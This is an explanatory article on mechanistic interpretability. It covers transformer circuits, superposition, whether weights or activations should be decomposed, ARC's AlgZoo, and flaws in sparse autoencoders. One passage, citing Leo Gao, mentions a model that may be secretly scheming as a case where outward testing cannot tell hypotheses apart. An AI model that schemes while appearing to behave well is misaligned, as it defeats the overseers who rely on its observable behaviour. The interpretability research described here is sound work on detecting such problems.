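# Decomposing neural networks into circuits, compared with sparse autoencoders and transcoders

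## Weights, activations, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training produces a large set of numbers, billions in a modern language model, and engineers can run the network without knowing what procedure it carries out. Researchers in this field try to recover that procedure. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to working back from a compiled program to readable source code.

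To recover the procedure, researchers divide the network into parts, but they disagree about what the parts are. Some study single neurons. Others train small auxiliary networks, called sparse autoencoders and transcoders, to pick out recurring patterns in the network's activity, then trace circuits through those patterns. A third group divides up the network's weights, the numbers that training produced. All of them rely on the same vocabulary and the same rough picture of how a language model works.

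### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It first replaces each token with a vector called an embedding, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The model then keeps one vector for each position in the text. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds its result to them, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Layers pass information to each other only through this stream, and researchers usually say that a layer "reads from" it and "writes to" it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final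 vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

The network alternates between two kinds of layer. One kind, the attention layer, carries information from one position to another. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at that position and at every earlier one. Softmax turns these products into proportions that sum to one, so the queries and keys determine how much of each position's value the head uses. The head averages the values in those proportions, multiplies the average by one more matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

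MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) work on one position at a time. Leaving out some constants, an MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = B · ReLU(A · x)

where x is the residual stream vector and A and B are matrices. Each row of A produces one number, and each such number belongs to one neuron. ReLU is the layer's nonlinearity: it replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. (Many models use a smoother function of similar shape.) Each neuron then writes its own column of B into the stream, scaled by the neuron's value. Without the nonlinearity A and B would multiply out into a single matrix, and the layer could never compute a threshold or a condition such as "inside a list and at the end of a line". An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

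The entries of all these matrices are the weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they then stay the same whatever text the model receives. The activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes one input: the stream vectors, the outputs of the heads, and the values of the neurons. A neuron has the same weights for a sonnet and a spreadsheet, but its activation may be 0 on the sonnet and 3 on the spreadsheet. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post from the interpretability research company Goodfire, compares weights to a program's source code and activations to the values its variables take while it runs. Similarly, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, describe activations as holding information and weights as reading, transforming and writing it.

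A network's weights are fixed, but not all of them are in use on every input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) gives two ways a weight can have no effect on a given input. If part of a weight matrix reads along a direction orthogonal to the current activation, the product is zero. If ReLU sets a neuron to zero, the column of output weights that multiplies that neuron has no effect on later computation. So one can ask which weights matter for a particular input.

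### Feature, circuit, mechanism

In Python code, a plain list ends with one closing square bracket, while a list inside another list may need two. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) worked out how one small transformer predicts which ending is needed. They trained it with nearly all its weights at zero so that there would be few connections to follow, and they say they are reasonably confident in the following account.

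1. The embedding of an opening bracket puts a signal into the residual stream that other tokens do not have: a bracket detector.
2. A head in an early attention layer spreads its attention evenly over the whole context. Its output is therefore the average of the detector over all tokens so far, and it writes this average into one coordinate of the stream. The number is larger in nested lists than in flat ones.
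3. A head in a later layer uses that number as its query. Softmax works here as a threshold: only if the number is large enough does the head write a signal that raises the score of the double closing bracket.

A researcher who found only the number in step 2, and saw that it rises with nesting depth, would know a feature of the network, which is that it represents how many brackets are open. To know the circuit, the researcher would have to know how the network computes that number and what it then does with it. The network computes the number as an average, which shrinks as the text grows. Two opening brackets among ten tokens average to 0.2, but among a hundred tokens they average to 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 that a flat list of ten tokens produces. Anyone who knows the circuit should therefore expect the model to fail on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues predicted this and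 tested the full model, which did fail. The same inputs also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

Most of the literature uses *feature* to mean a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. A direction here is a fixed pattern across the numbers of a vector, and the vector contains more of that pattern when the property is more strongly present. If several features are present, their patterns add. Definitions differ beyond this. In *Zoom In*, an essay on image classifiers that gave the field much of its vocabulary, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a feature as any scalar function of the input, but in practice meant directions and often single neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) thought "any function" too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus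 car". They also considered "a property that people can understand", which excludes properties people don't yet understand, such as any that a protein-folding network may have discovered before chemists. They settled loosely on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define a feature as a unit of representation that does not break down into simpler independent factors.

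Confusingly, many papers also use "feature" for the units that a sparse autoencoder learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls those units *latents* instead. The distinction is worth keeping because it takes evidence to show that a latent matches something the network itself represents.

A *circuit* is a set of parts, together with the connections between them, that computes a given behaviour. Olah and colleagues used neurons or directions as the parts and the weights between them as the connections. Gao and colleagues use smaller parts, including single neurons and single reads from and writes to the residual stream, and count every nonzero weight between two parts as a connection. By that count, the bracket circuit has seven parts and four connections. Two other uses of the word can mislead newcomers. In the 2021 framework for transformers,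 Elhage and colleagues used "QK circuit" for the weights that determine where an attention head looks and "OV circuit" for those that determine what it copies, regardless of the behaviour those weights serve. A graph of what influenced the output on one prompt is also often called a circuit, although it covers only that prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, distinguish such graphs from "global circuit analysis", which would hold for the model more broadly.

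*Mechanism*, the loosest of these terms, means a part of the network's computation that one can study in relative isolation. Bushnaq and colleagues say they start without a strong view of what a mechanism is. They assume only that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise it would have no separable parts to find, and they grant in a footnote that one might doubt whether mechanisms exist at all outside toy networks. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish activations, which are the inputs and outputs of mechanisms, from the weights and nonlinearities that implement the mechanisms. This distinction matters a good deal for comparing methods. In the bracket example, the depth number is an activation, while the head that does the averaging is at least part of a mechanism.

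### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons are the obvious candidates for a network's parts. The nonlinearity in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, so one might hope to find one feature in each. By contrast, a single coordinate of the residual stream need not mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

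Some neurons are like that, but many others are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several things with no apparent connection. Olah and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They looked for a subtle visual resemblance that could explain this and found none. The neuron detects whiskers and eyes on cats, and shiny bodywork on cars. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret. If two connected neurons each respond to five things, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations, and the weight alone gives no way to separate them.

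The group saw how this can happen in the same network. One layer contained a clean car detector, but the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this *superposition*. Later papers use the word more generally, for a network representing more features than it has dimensions by using slightly overlapping directions.

For example, a plane can represent three features as arrows of length 1 from the same point, at 120 degrees to one another. The plane has only two dimensions, so the three arrows cannot all be at right angles to one another. The stored vector is the sum of the arrows for the features that are present. Taking the dot product of this vector with a feature's arrow, then applying ReLU, reads that feature back. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½.

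| Features present | Dot products with the three arrows | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| first only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the recovery is perfect because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. With two present, both come back at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, there is roughly a 10% chance that when one occurs, at least one other does too. That chance rises to 75% if each is present half the time.

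The arrows also show why superposition would produce polysemantic neurons. The network's two neurons correspond to the horizontal and vertical axes of the plane. No matter how we rotate the axes, each is perpendicular to at most one arrow, so each neuron's value changes with at least two of the features.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a long list of sparse features into a narrow layer and then recover it. Triangles of this kind appeared without being designed in, along with opposite pairs, tetrahedra and pentagons. They measured the fraction of a dimension each feature gets by dividing the squared length of its arrow by the sum of the squared overlaps of all arrows with its direction. For the triangle, each feature gets 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ of a dimension, so the three together fill the two dimensions available. When features were frequent rather than sparse, the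 networks kept the most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. Networks with no nonlinearity never used superposition.

Superposition works much better in real layers, which have thousands of dimensions, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition is therefore a plausible explanation for the polysemantic neurons in language models. It remains a hypothesis because the toy networks only show that it can happen, and Bereska and Gavves list other possible causes.

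### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering, whether of an engine or of a neural network, into three steps. First comes decomposition, which breaks the object into simpler parts. The second step is to describe the parts, by forming hypotheses about what each one does and how they interact. The third is to validate the descriptions by testing whether the hypotheses hold. A failed test sends the researcher back either to a better description or to a different set of parts. In the bracket case, cutting the model down to seven parts was the decomposition, "this head averages the bracket detector" was a description, and the failure on long lists was a validation. Many researchers regard the first step as the unsolved one. (There is also work that runs in the opposite direction, beginning with a concept such as "this statement is false" and searching the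 network for something that corresponds to it.)

*L0*, the number of nonzero entries in a list, appears in every comparison of decompositions. Researchers mostly use it for the number of units active on one input. When Cao and colleagues split a weight matrix of the small language model GPT-2 into 24,576 pieces, they set the average L0 to 32, so about one piece in 770 was active on a given token. A low L0 leaves fewer parts to inspect but does not prove that they are the right parts. For example, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible input would have an L0 of 1 and explain nothing. Gao and colleagues use the same symbol for the number of nonzero weights in a model, which does not vary with the input.

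The standard validation method is *ablation*, which means removing a part, or replacing its value with a baseline, and seeing what changes. Setting an activation to zero is simple, but if a neuron sits near 5 on all ordinary text, zero is an unusual value for it, and that may be what causes the damage. Mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues use, fixes the activation at its average over the training data, so it removes only what the part contributes by varying. They ablate everything outside the circuit to test whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and ablate only the circuit to test whether it is necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues ablate pieces of the weights rather than activations, and their test is stricter. If a set of pieces is unused on some input, removing any combination of them, wholly or in part, should leave the output unchanged.

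## Why decomposition is said to be the bottleneck

The most explicit case for treating decomposition as the bottleneck comes from Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq and a few colleagues, who developed it at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and then at Goodfire. It has four premises:

1. To predict what a network will do on inputs unlike the ones people have tested, one has to know the algorithm it runs.
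2. People can understand an algorithm this large only by studying its parts separately.
3. The parts that are visible in the architecture (neurons, attention heads, layers) often do not match the parts that do distinct jobs.
4. The parts that researchers now learn with sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe activations, and leave out the operations that the weights perform on them.

If this is true, a bad decomposition also spoils the later steps, because researchers label the wrong things and then test those labels.

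The premises do not all have the same supporters. Sharkey and colleagues wrote their review with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, and it covers unsolved problems in finding the parts, describing them and validating the descriptions. The people who make the complaint about activations most strongly are also building an alternative to sparse autoencoders that divides up the weights. Before working on this alternative, Sharkey worked on sparse autoencoders as a solution to superposition, according to the MATS page *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, a project description for a programme that trains safety researchers.

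### The four premises

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal, such as more precise control. They want to know the mechanisms because a network can reach correct answers by unexpected methods. One small transformer learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic, by a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only afterwards. Image models tend to recognise elephants more by skin texture than by shape, and some have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A classifier that relies on fingers would score well on fishing photographs but presumably badly on photographs of fish in the sea, and a test using only fishing photographs would not reveal the problem.

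Leo Gao, who worked on the bracket circuit, makes a similar case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares studying behaviour from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which yields little information per experiment and often a misleading picture. With a proper debugger, he argues, a programmer can find many wrong assumptions at once. He thinks the difference matters most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, such as when one of them is that the model is scheming. Ordinary testing also predicts a good deal, so these arguments don't prove that prediction requires knowing the algorithm. Bushnaq and colleagues make the more cautious claim that, without an account in terms of the weights, it is hard to know how a network will perform on a different kind of data and hard to edit it precisely. Researchers also disagree about how much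 of this understanding is needed for safety work.

Bushnaq and colleagues treat the premise about parts almost as part of the definition of reverse engineering. Sharkey and colleagues come closer to giving a reason for it. They say mechanistic interpretability depends on a hypothesis from deep learning research that networks generalise because they use the same computation for many inputs. If one mechanism handles a thousand sentences, researchers can study it once instead of a thousand times. But researchers are still assuming that trained networks have separable parts.

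The mismatch between architecture and function is the most familiar premise, because of polysemantic neurons. Sharkey and colleagues state that networks "do not naturally decompose into architectural components", while Bushnaq and colleagues write only that such components "don't always" correspond to individual, interpretable computations. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since some researchers now argue that ordinary neurons are better units than the field had assumed. Sharkey has raised the same worry about tasks, because researchers who choose a behaviour and then search for the attention heads responsible may have chosen something that the network does not compute as a single task.

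*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) says it "remains unclear" how best to decompose a network's parameters into mechanistic components. More than a year later, Bushnaq and colleagues still saw "little progress" on how weights and nonlinearities compute with the representations that others found. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, argues that decomposing a layer's activations in isolation will probably miss the features that the network's own computations use and instead yield "features of the activations", which capture statistical patterns in the data.

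A reader of the post gave an example of this difference. Suppose a layer only rotates a plane, and the data happen to lie along a complicated curve in that plane. A dictionary trained on the activations will split the curve into many latents. A transcoder will do the same, even though it learns to predict the layer's output from its input. The layer's weights have nothing to do with the curve. A researcher could describe each latent correctly and validate the description by removing the latent and seeing the output change as predicted, but would still end up with a long list of detectors for a layer that only rotates the plane.

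Other readers who commented on the post were less convinced. If researchers change a feature during a run and the output changes as expected, they have some evidence that the network uses that feature. One reader thought it would hardly matter if a dictionary listed "red square" and "red circle" while the network represented colour and shape separately, because people would still learn which concepts were present and could add the two effects to get the effect of red. Another pointed out that weights alone do not show whether a classifier is safe, because people also need to know what it is classifying, and that information comes from the data.

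The post's defenders replied that containing all the information cannot be enough, because the plain list of neuron values contains it too. In their view, working out the network's features from what it computes downstream is "the whole job of a decomposition". They agreed that they had no conclusive argument, and said this was why the title has "may be". The reply about neuron values seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the title's: activations are incomplete evidence about the parts, and may still be a useful place to start.

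### The objection from complex systems

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers (2025), disputes the premise that a large network can be understood through its parts. It argues that large networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak nonlinear connections and the whole has properties that a small number of the same components would not have. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. The commentary also argues that if someone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph, that would suggest the model never needed to be so large. A summary that keeps only the main features would also leave out the rare cases, where the risks often are.

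Bushnaq and colleagues want few pieces to matter *on any one input*. The complete list of pieces can be very long, and can even contain more pieces than a weight matrix has rows and columns. The argument about length counts against a short description of the whole network, which Sharkey's group is not looking for.

A commenter on Gao's essay replies that being certain about even one question would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the network that could change the answer, and therefore understanding all the detail after all. Two findings made the commenter less hopeful that approximate arguments would be enough. One is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have removed. The other is negative heads, attention heads that push against the answer the rest of the model favours. Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even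 be possible", but argues that it is worth attempting because the benefit would be large if it worked. The commenter still wants most of this research to continue, mainly because it may produce new tools and apply to future systems.

The comparisons with other sciences are a weaker objection to decomposition than they seem. Biologists don't start from subatomic particles, but they do work with parts such as organs, cells and proteins. The commentator's preferred alternative, representation engineering, finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for instance to make a model more honest. Those patterns are also parts of a kind, so the objection is largely about how big the useful parts are. The commentator also mentions that models often keep the same overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, but this fits the premise that layers are the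 wrong units.

There is at least one counterexample for rare cases. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from the bracket circuit that their network would fail on long nested lists. But they had built that network to be easy to interpret, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

AI Frontiers also lists a decade of disappointments. Saliency maps highlight the regions of an image that seem to matter most to a classifier, but in 2020 researchers randomized some of the network's layers and found that the maps barely changed. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but in a second dataset it responded most to other kinds. A DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performs one task, but the components they identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind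 researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

The commentator thinks this record suggests that networks may have no neat set of parts that people could understand. Sharkey's group can read much of it as a sign that researchers keep choosing the wrong parts. Researchers could make progress on the disagreement by testing whether people can fully understand networks so small that size cannot be the obstacle.

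### AlgZoo

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mostly on theory, released *AlgZoo*, a set of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The next largest that it had studied at length had 432, and ARC had failed to understand it as fully.

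ARC has an unusually strict standard for full understanding. It treats an explanation as an estimate of the model's accuracy that someone deduces from the weights, without running the model on examples. ARC judges these estimates in two ways. The first is whether the deduction gets as close to the true accuracy as running the model on random inputs would, given the same amount of computation. The second, called surprise accounting, adds up in bits how surprising each check in the explanation was and how surprising the accuracy still is afterwards. ARC considers the understanding full if this total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model.

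ARC has worked longest on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a list of neuron values h at each step:

h(t+1) = ReLU(W · h(t) + v · x(t))

After the last number, another matrix turns h into one score for each position. With d neurons and n numbers, the model has d² + d + nd weights.

| Neurons | Numbers read | Weights | Accuracy | State of ARC's understanding |
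|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | wrong about once in 13,000 | full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | partial |

The smallest of these models receives two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC showed that the difference between the model's two scores has the form a·x₀ − b·x₁, where a and b are positive and take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of the regions, the larger coefficient is on the side that guarantees a right answer. In the other two, a and b agree to about one part in 2¹¹, so the line at which the model switches its answer is almost exactly the correct one, x₀ = x₁. The area between the two lines covers about 1 / (2π × 2¹¹) of the inputs, or one in 13,000, very close to the error rate that ARC measured. The checks take 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4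 bits for the first four regions and about 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that training applied.

Checking every region soon becomes impossible, because the number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth. For the model with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. For the model with 432 weights, it looked for features. Two of the 16 neurons receive almost nothing from the others. One holds roughly the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and the other holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. Three more neurons build on these two, and two of the three compute a maximum that leaves out one earlier number. Such maxima suit the task because, when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. ARC also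 designed a 22-neuron network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy.

The trained model was harder. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade network. ARC's descriptions were only approximately true, and the errors mattered more for more complex neurons. It could not use what it had learned to estimate accuracy adequately.

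The dense neurons are a decomposition problem, since ARC had not found parts that separate there. The accumulating errors are a different problem, because even with the right parts, roughly correct descriptions may not add up to a good prediction. The argument about length does not explain this case, since the model has only 432 weights. ARC regards fully understanding such small networks as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a large language model, because large language models can easily do the same tasks. Someone with a looser standard might say that ARC already understands this model fairly well.

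ARC's longer-term plan might not require parts that people can name. ARC wants algorithms that make these estimates automatically, and says that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for the approach. A later paper in this line of work, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), tracks how the weights transform the distribution of inputs, using cumulants (statistics such as the mean and variance, and higher-order versions of them). For wide MLPs with random weights, this method beat sampling at estimating the expected loss. If it worked equally well on trained networks, people could make some predictions from the weights without first dividing the network into understandable pieces. This is very uncertain, because random networks have not learned anything, and the conjecture for trained networks assumes access to information about how training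 selected the weights. The comparison with sampling also counts arithmetic operations, but the method spends most of its running time on operations that make up a small fraction of that count.

### Other candidates for the bottleneck

The field may also lack good measures of success. ARC suspects that researchers have neglected small networks partly because they are unsure what "explanation" and "full understanding" mean. A common way to score the interpretability of a sparse autoencoder is to have a language model describe each latent, then measure how well the description predicts when the latent is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights could score surprisingly close to those trained on a fully trained transformer, so such scores are not much help in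 choosing between two decompositions.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* criticizes "loss recovered", a common measure of how much performance a model keeps when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations. The measure depends on how badly the model performs with those activations set to zero. If zeroing them raises the loss from 3 to 13, a reconstruction that recovers 98% of the difference still leaves the loss at 3.2, which can be a serious decline for a language model. Bushnaq says he does not know a really good alternative, but his best suggestion is to ask how much computation it would take to train a model from scratch to the same loss.

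Gao disagrees that measures are the bottleneck, though he reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest ones researchers can devise. One demanding test would be to write an explanation of when each feature is active, generate activations from the explanation alone, substitute them for the real ones in the model, and check whether it still works as well. He argues that because every method fails the hardest tests, the field can keep moving to harder ones and will know when it has improved. He considers incentives a bigger problem, because a more rigorous result often looks no more impressive in a paper than the less rigorous one before it. His argument is persuasive about the long run. In the meantime, a test that gives every method zero cannot be used to tell which of two methods is better, and at least some of the easier tests give similar scores to trained and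 random networks.

Labour and scale are also limits. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and traced only a few paths by hand for a few prompts. They hope to automate the tracing, but automation would help much less if the parts were wrong. AlgZoo shows that people can get stuck long before scale becomes an issue.

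Sharkey and Bushnaq themselves raise the candidate that is most awkward for the original argument. Their methods look for short descriptions, and on the MATS page they write that they are "not yet confident" of having the right type of description. A sparse autoencoder looks for a short description of the activations on each input, while their own method looks for a short description of the weights that matter on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they ultimately want a short description of the computation, for which the weights are only a proxy, and that they have no general measure of how simple a piece of computation is. Until someone settles which type of description is right, two methods can each succeed by their own standard and still divide the same network differently.

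Sharkey and Bushnaq think part of the answer may be manifolds, here the smooth curves or surfaces along which activations lie. The layer that rotates a plane suggests why. A dictionary needs many latents to cover the curve, but the whole operation can be described as "this layer rotates the curve".

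## What sparse autoencoders find

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became the most popular response to superposition. An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned list, called the dictionary. If a layer stores features as overlapping directions and only a few features are present at a time, a good dictionary should contain those directions.

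### Encoder, decoder and loss

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an OpenAI paper that predates the work on bracket circuits, write the standard SAE in two lines:

z = ReLU(E · (x − b) + c)

x̂ = D · z + b

Here x is the activation vector of one layer at one token. The first line is the encoder, where each row of the matrix E produces one entry of z, the activation of one latent. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's column of D, called its dictionary vector, and adds up the results. The vectors b and c are learned constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. An SAE usually has many more latents than x has entries. The largest SAE in the paper had 16 million latents.

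Training adjusts E, D, b and c to lower a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, known as an L1 penalty, increases with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets its strength. Without it, the SAE could use thousands of latents at once, and the result would be no easier to read than the original neurons. As a side effect, the penalty makes every active latent a little too weak. If one latent with a dictionary vector of length 1 has to reconstruct an activation of length 2, the loss is lowest when the latent's value is 2 − λ/2, so λ = 0.2 gives 1.9.

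Gao and colleagues avoided this by dropping the penalty. Their encoder keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone and L0 is k. This top-k rule gave better reconstructions at the same sparsity. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died during training, meaning they had not been active in 10 million tokens. In the 16-million-latent SAE, they reduced this to 7% by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

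The three arrows at 120 degrees, which let a two-dimensional layer represent three features, are a convenient test case. Suppose an SAE uses these arrows, each of length 1, as both its dictionary vectors and the rows of its encoder, with b and c set to zero.

| Activation | Dot products | After ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × first arrow | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2 × first arrow |
| first + second arrow | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ × (first + second arrow) |

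The SAE recovers the first activation exactly, but interference between the two arrows halves the second. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the second row but make the first wrong. So even an SAE with the correct dictionary can make errors when features occur together.

A larger dictionary can remove this error, but its latents may not match the layer's features. The sum of the first two arrows has length 1 and points halfway between them. If we add a fourth dictionary vector in that direction and the encoder keeps only the largest latent, the SAE reconstructs both activations exactly with one latent each, which is a perfect result under the training loss. However, the layer still represents only three features. The fourth latent stands for a combination of the first two, and whenever it is active, the latent for the first feature is inactive even though that feature is present.

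### A state without the step that produced it

An SAE describes a layer's state as a list of active directions. Two layers that reached the same states by different calculations would get the same dictionary. To find out how a layer computed the state, researchers need further analysis afterwards, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as potentially laborious, expensive and dependent on the choice of dataset. (Transcoders respond to this by predicting a layer's output from its input.)

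The list also leaves out how the features are arranged. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites work on GPT-2 in which a group of latents for the days of the week reconstructs activations that lie around a circle. Someone reading only the names of the active latents would see separate weekday detectors and no circle. Sharkey and colleagues think this may or may not be serious. If understanding a network requires only the relations between a few neighbouring features, researchers can add them by hand. If it requires the arrangement of all the features at once, a plain list is the wrong kind of description.

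### Splitting, composition and absorption

Researchers at Anthropic noticed early on that latents divide as dictionaries grow, which is called *feature splitting*. One of their small SAEs had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Sharkey and colleagues note that people disagree about whether feature splitting is a problem. It looks fairly harmless in a case like base64, where the larger SAE represents the same kind of text in more detail.

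Composition is harder to excuse. It occurs when a dictionary has a single latent for "red square" even though the network represents colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues point out that the training loss encourages this because fewer latents need to be active. With three colours and three shapes, six separate latents can describe any coloured shape, but two must be active each time, whereas a dictionary of nine combined latents needs only one active. The fourth arrow in the worked example arises in the same way.

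Sharkey and colleagues name a related fault, *absorption*, in which a general latent stays off in some cases it should cover. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". Training can reduce the number of active latents, without worsening the reconstruction, by adding the "begins with S" direction to the dictionary vector for "short". The general latent then stays off whenever that word appears. But a researcher who labels the general latent from the texts on which it is most active will call it "begins with S" and have no reason to suspect that it misses some of those words.

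Common scoring methods are lenient toward labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" gets a high score because it covers every case in which the unit is active, even though it also covers many in which the unit is inactive. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and their units become more specific.

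### Do different dictionaries agree?

If SAEs recovered the network's own features, all good dictionaries beyond a certain size should contain the same ones. Leask and colleagues tested this on eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made of units that cannot be divided further, and they looked for violations of these conditions.

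One test of completeness is to move latents one at a time from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. Some latents lowered the error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others raised it because the smaller SAE already had a similar latent, and the same information was now counted twice. The cosine similarity between dictionary vectors from the two SAEs (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) predicted the outcome fairly well, with a threshold of about 0.7. By that criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE had no counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On text containing that phrase, the smallest SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the SAE that had the latent.

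This shows that the small dictionaries are incomplete, as expected for an SAE with no more latents than the layer has dimensions. The second test is more damaging because it concerns the large ones. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of a large SAE instead of on activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each vector. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split the latent for rugby into sport, Ireland and words starting with R, among other things. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

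The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors, so that list of parts leaves out a good deal of "Einstein". The meta-SAE is also trained under the same pressure towards sparsity as any other SAE, so its latents may not be the real atoms. The experiment does show that a large SAE's latents often divide further, into parts that resemble the latents of a smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes of SAE and use whichever suits the task.

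Even SAEs of the same size agree poorly on which features they find. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents appeared under different seeds. The older design with the L1 penalty was more consistent than the top-k design, even at equal sparsity, but the top-k design gives better reconstructions.

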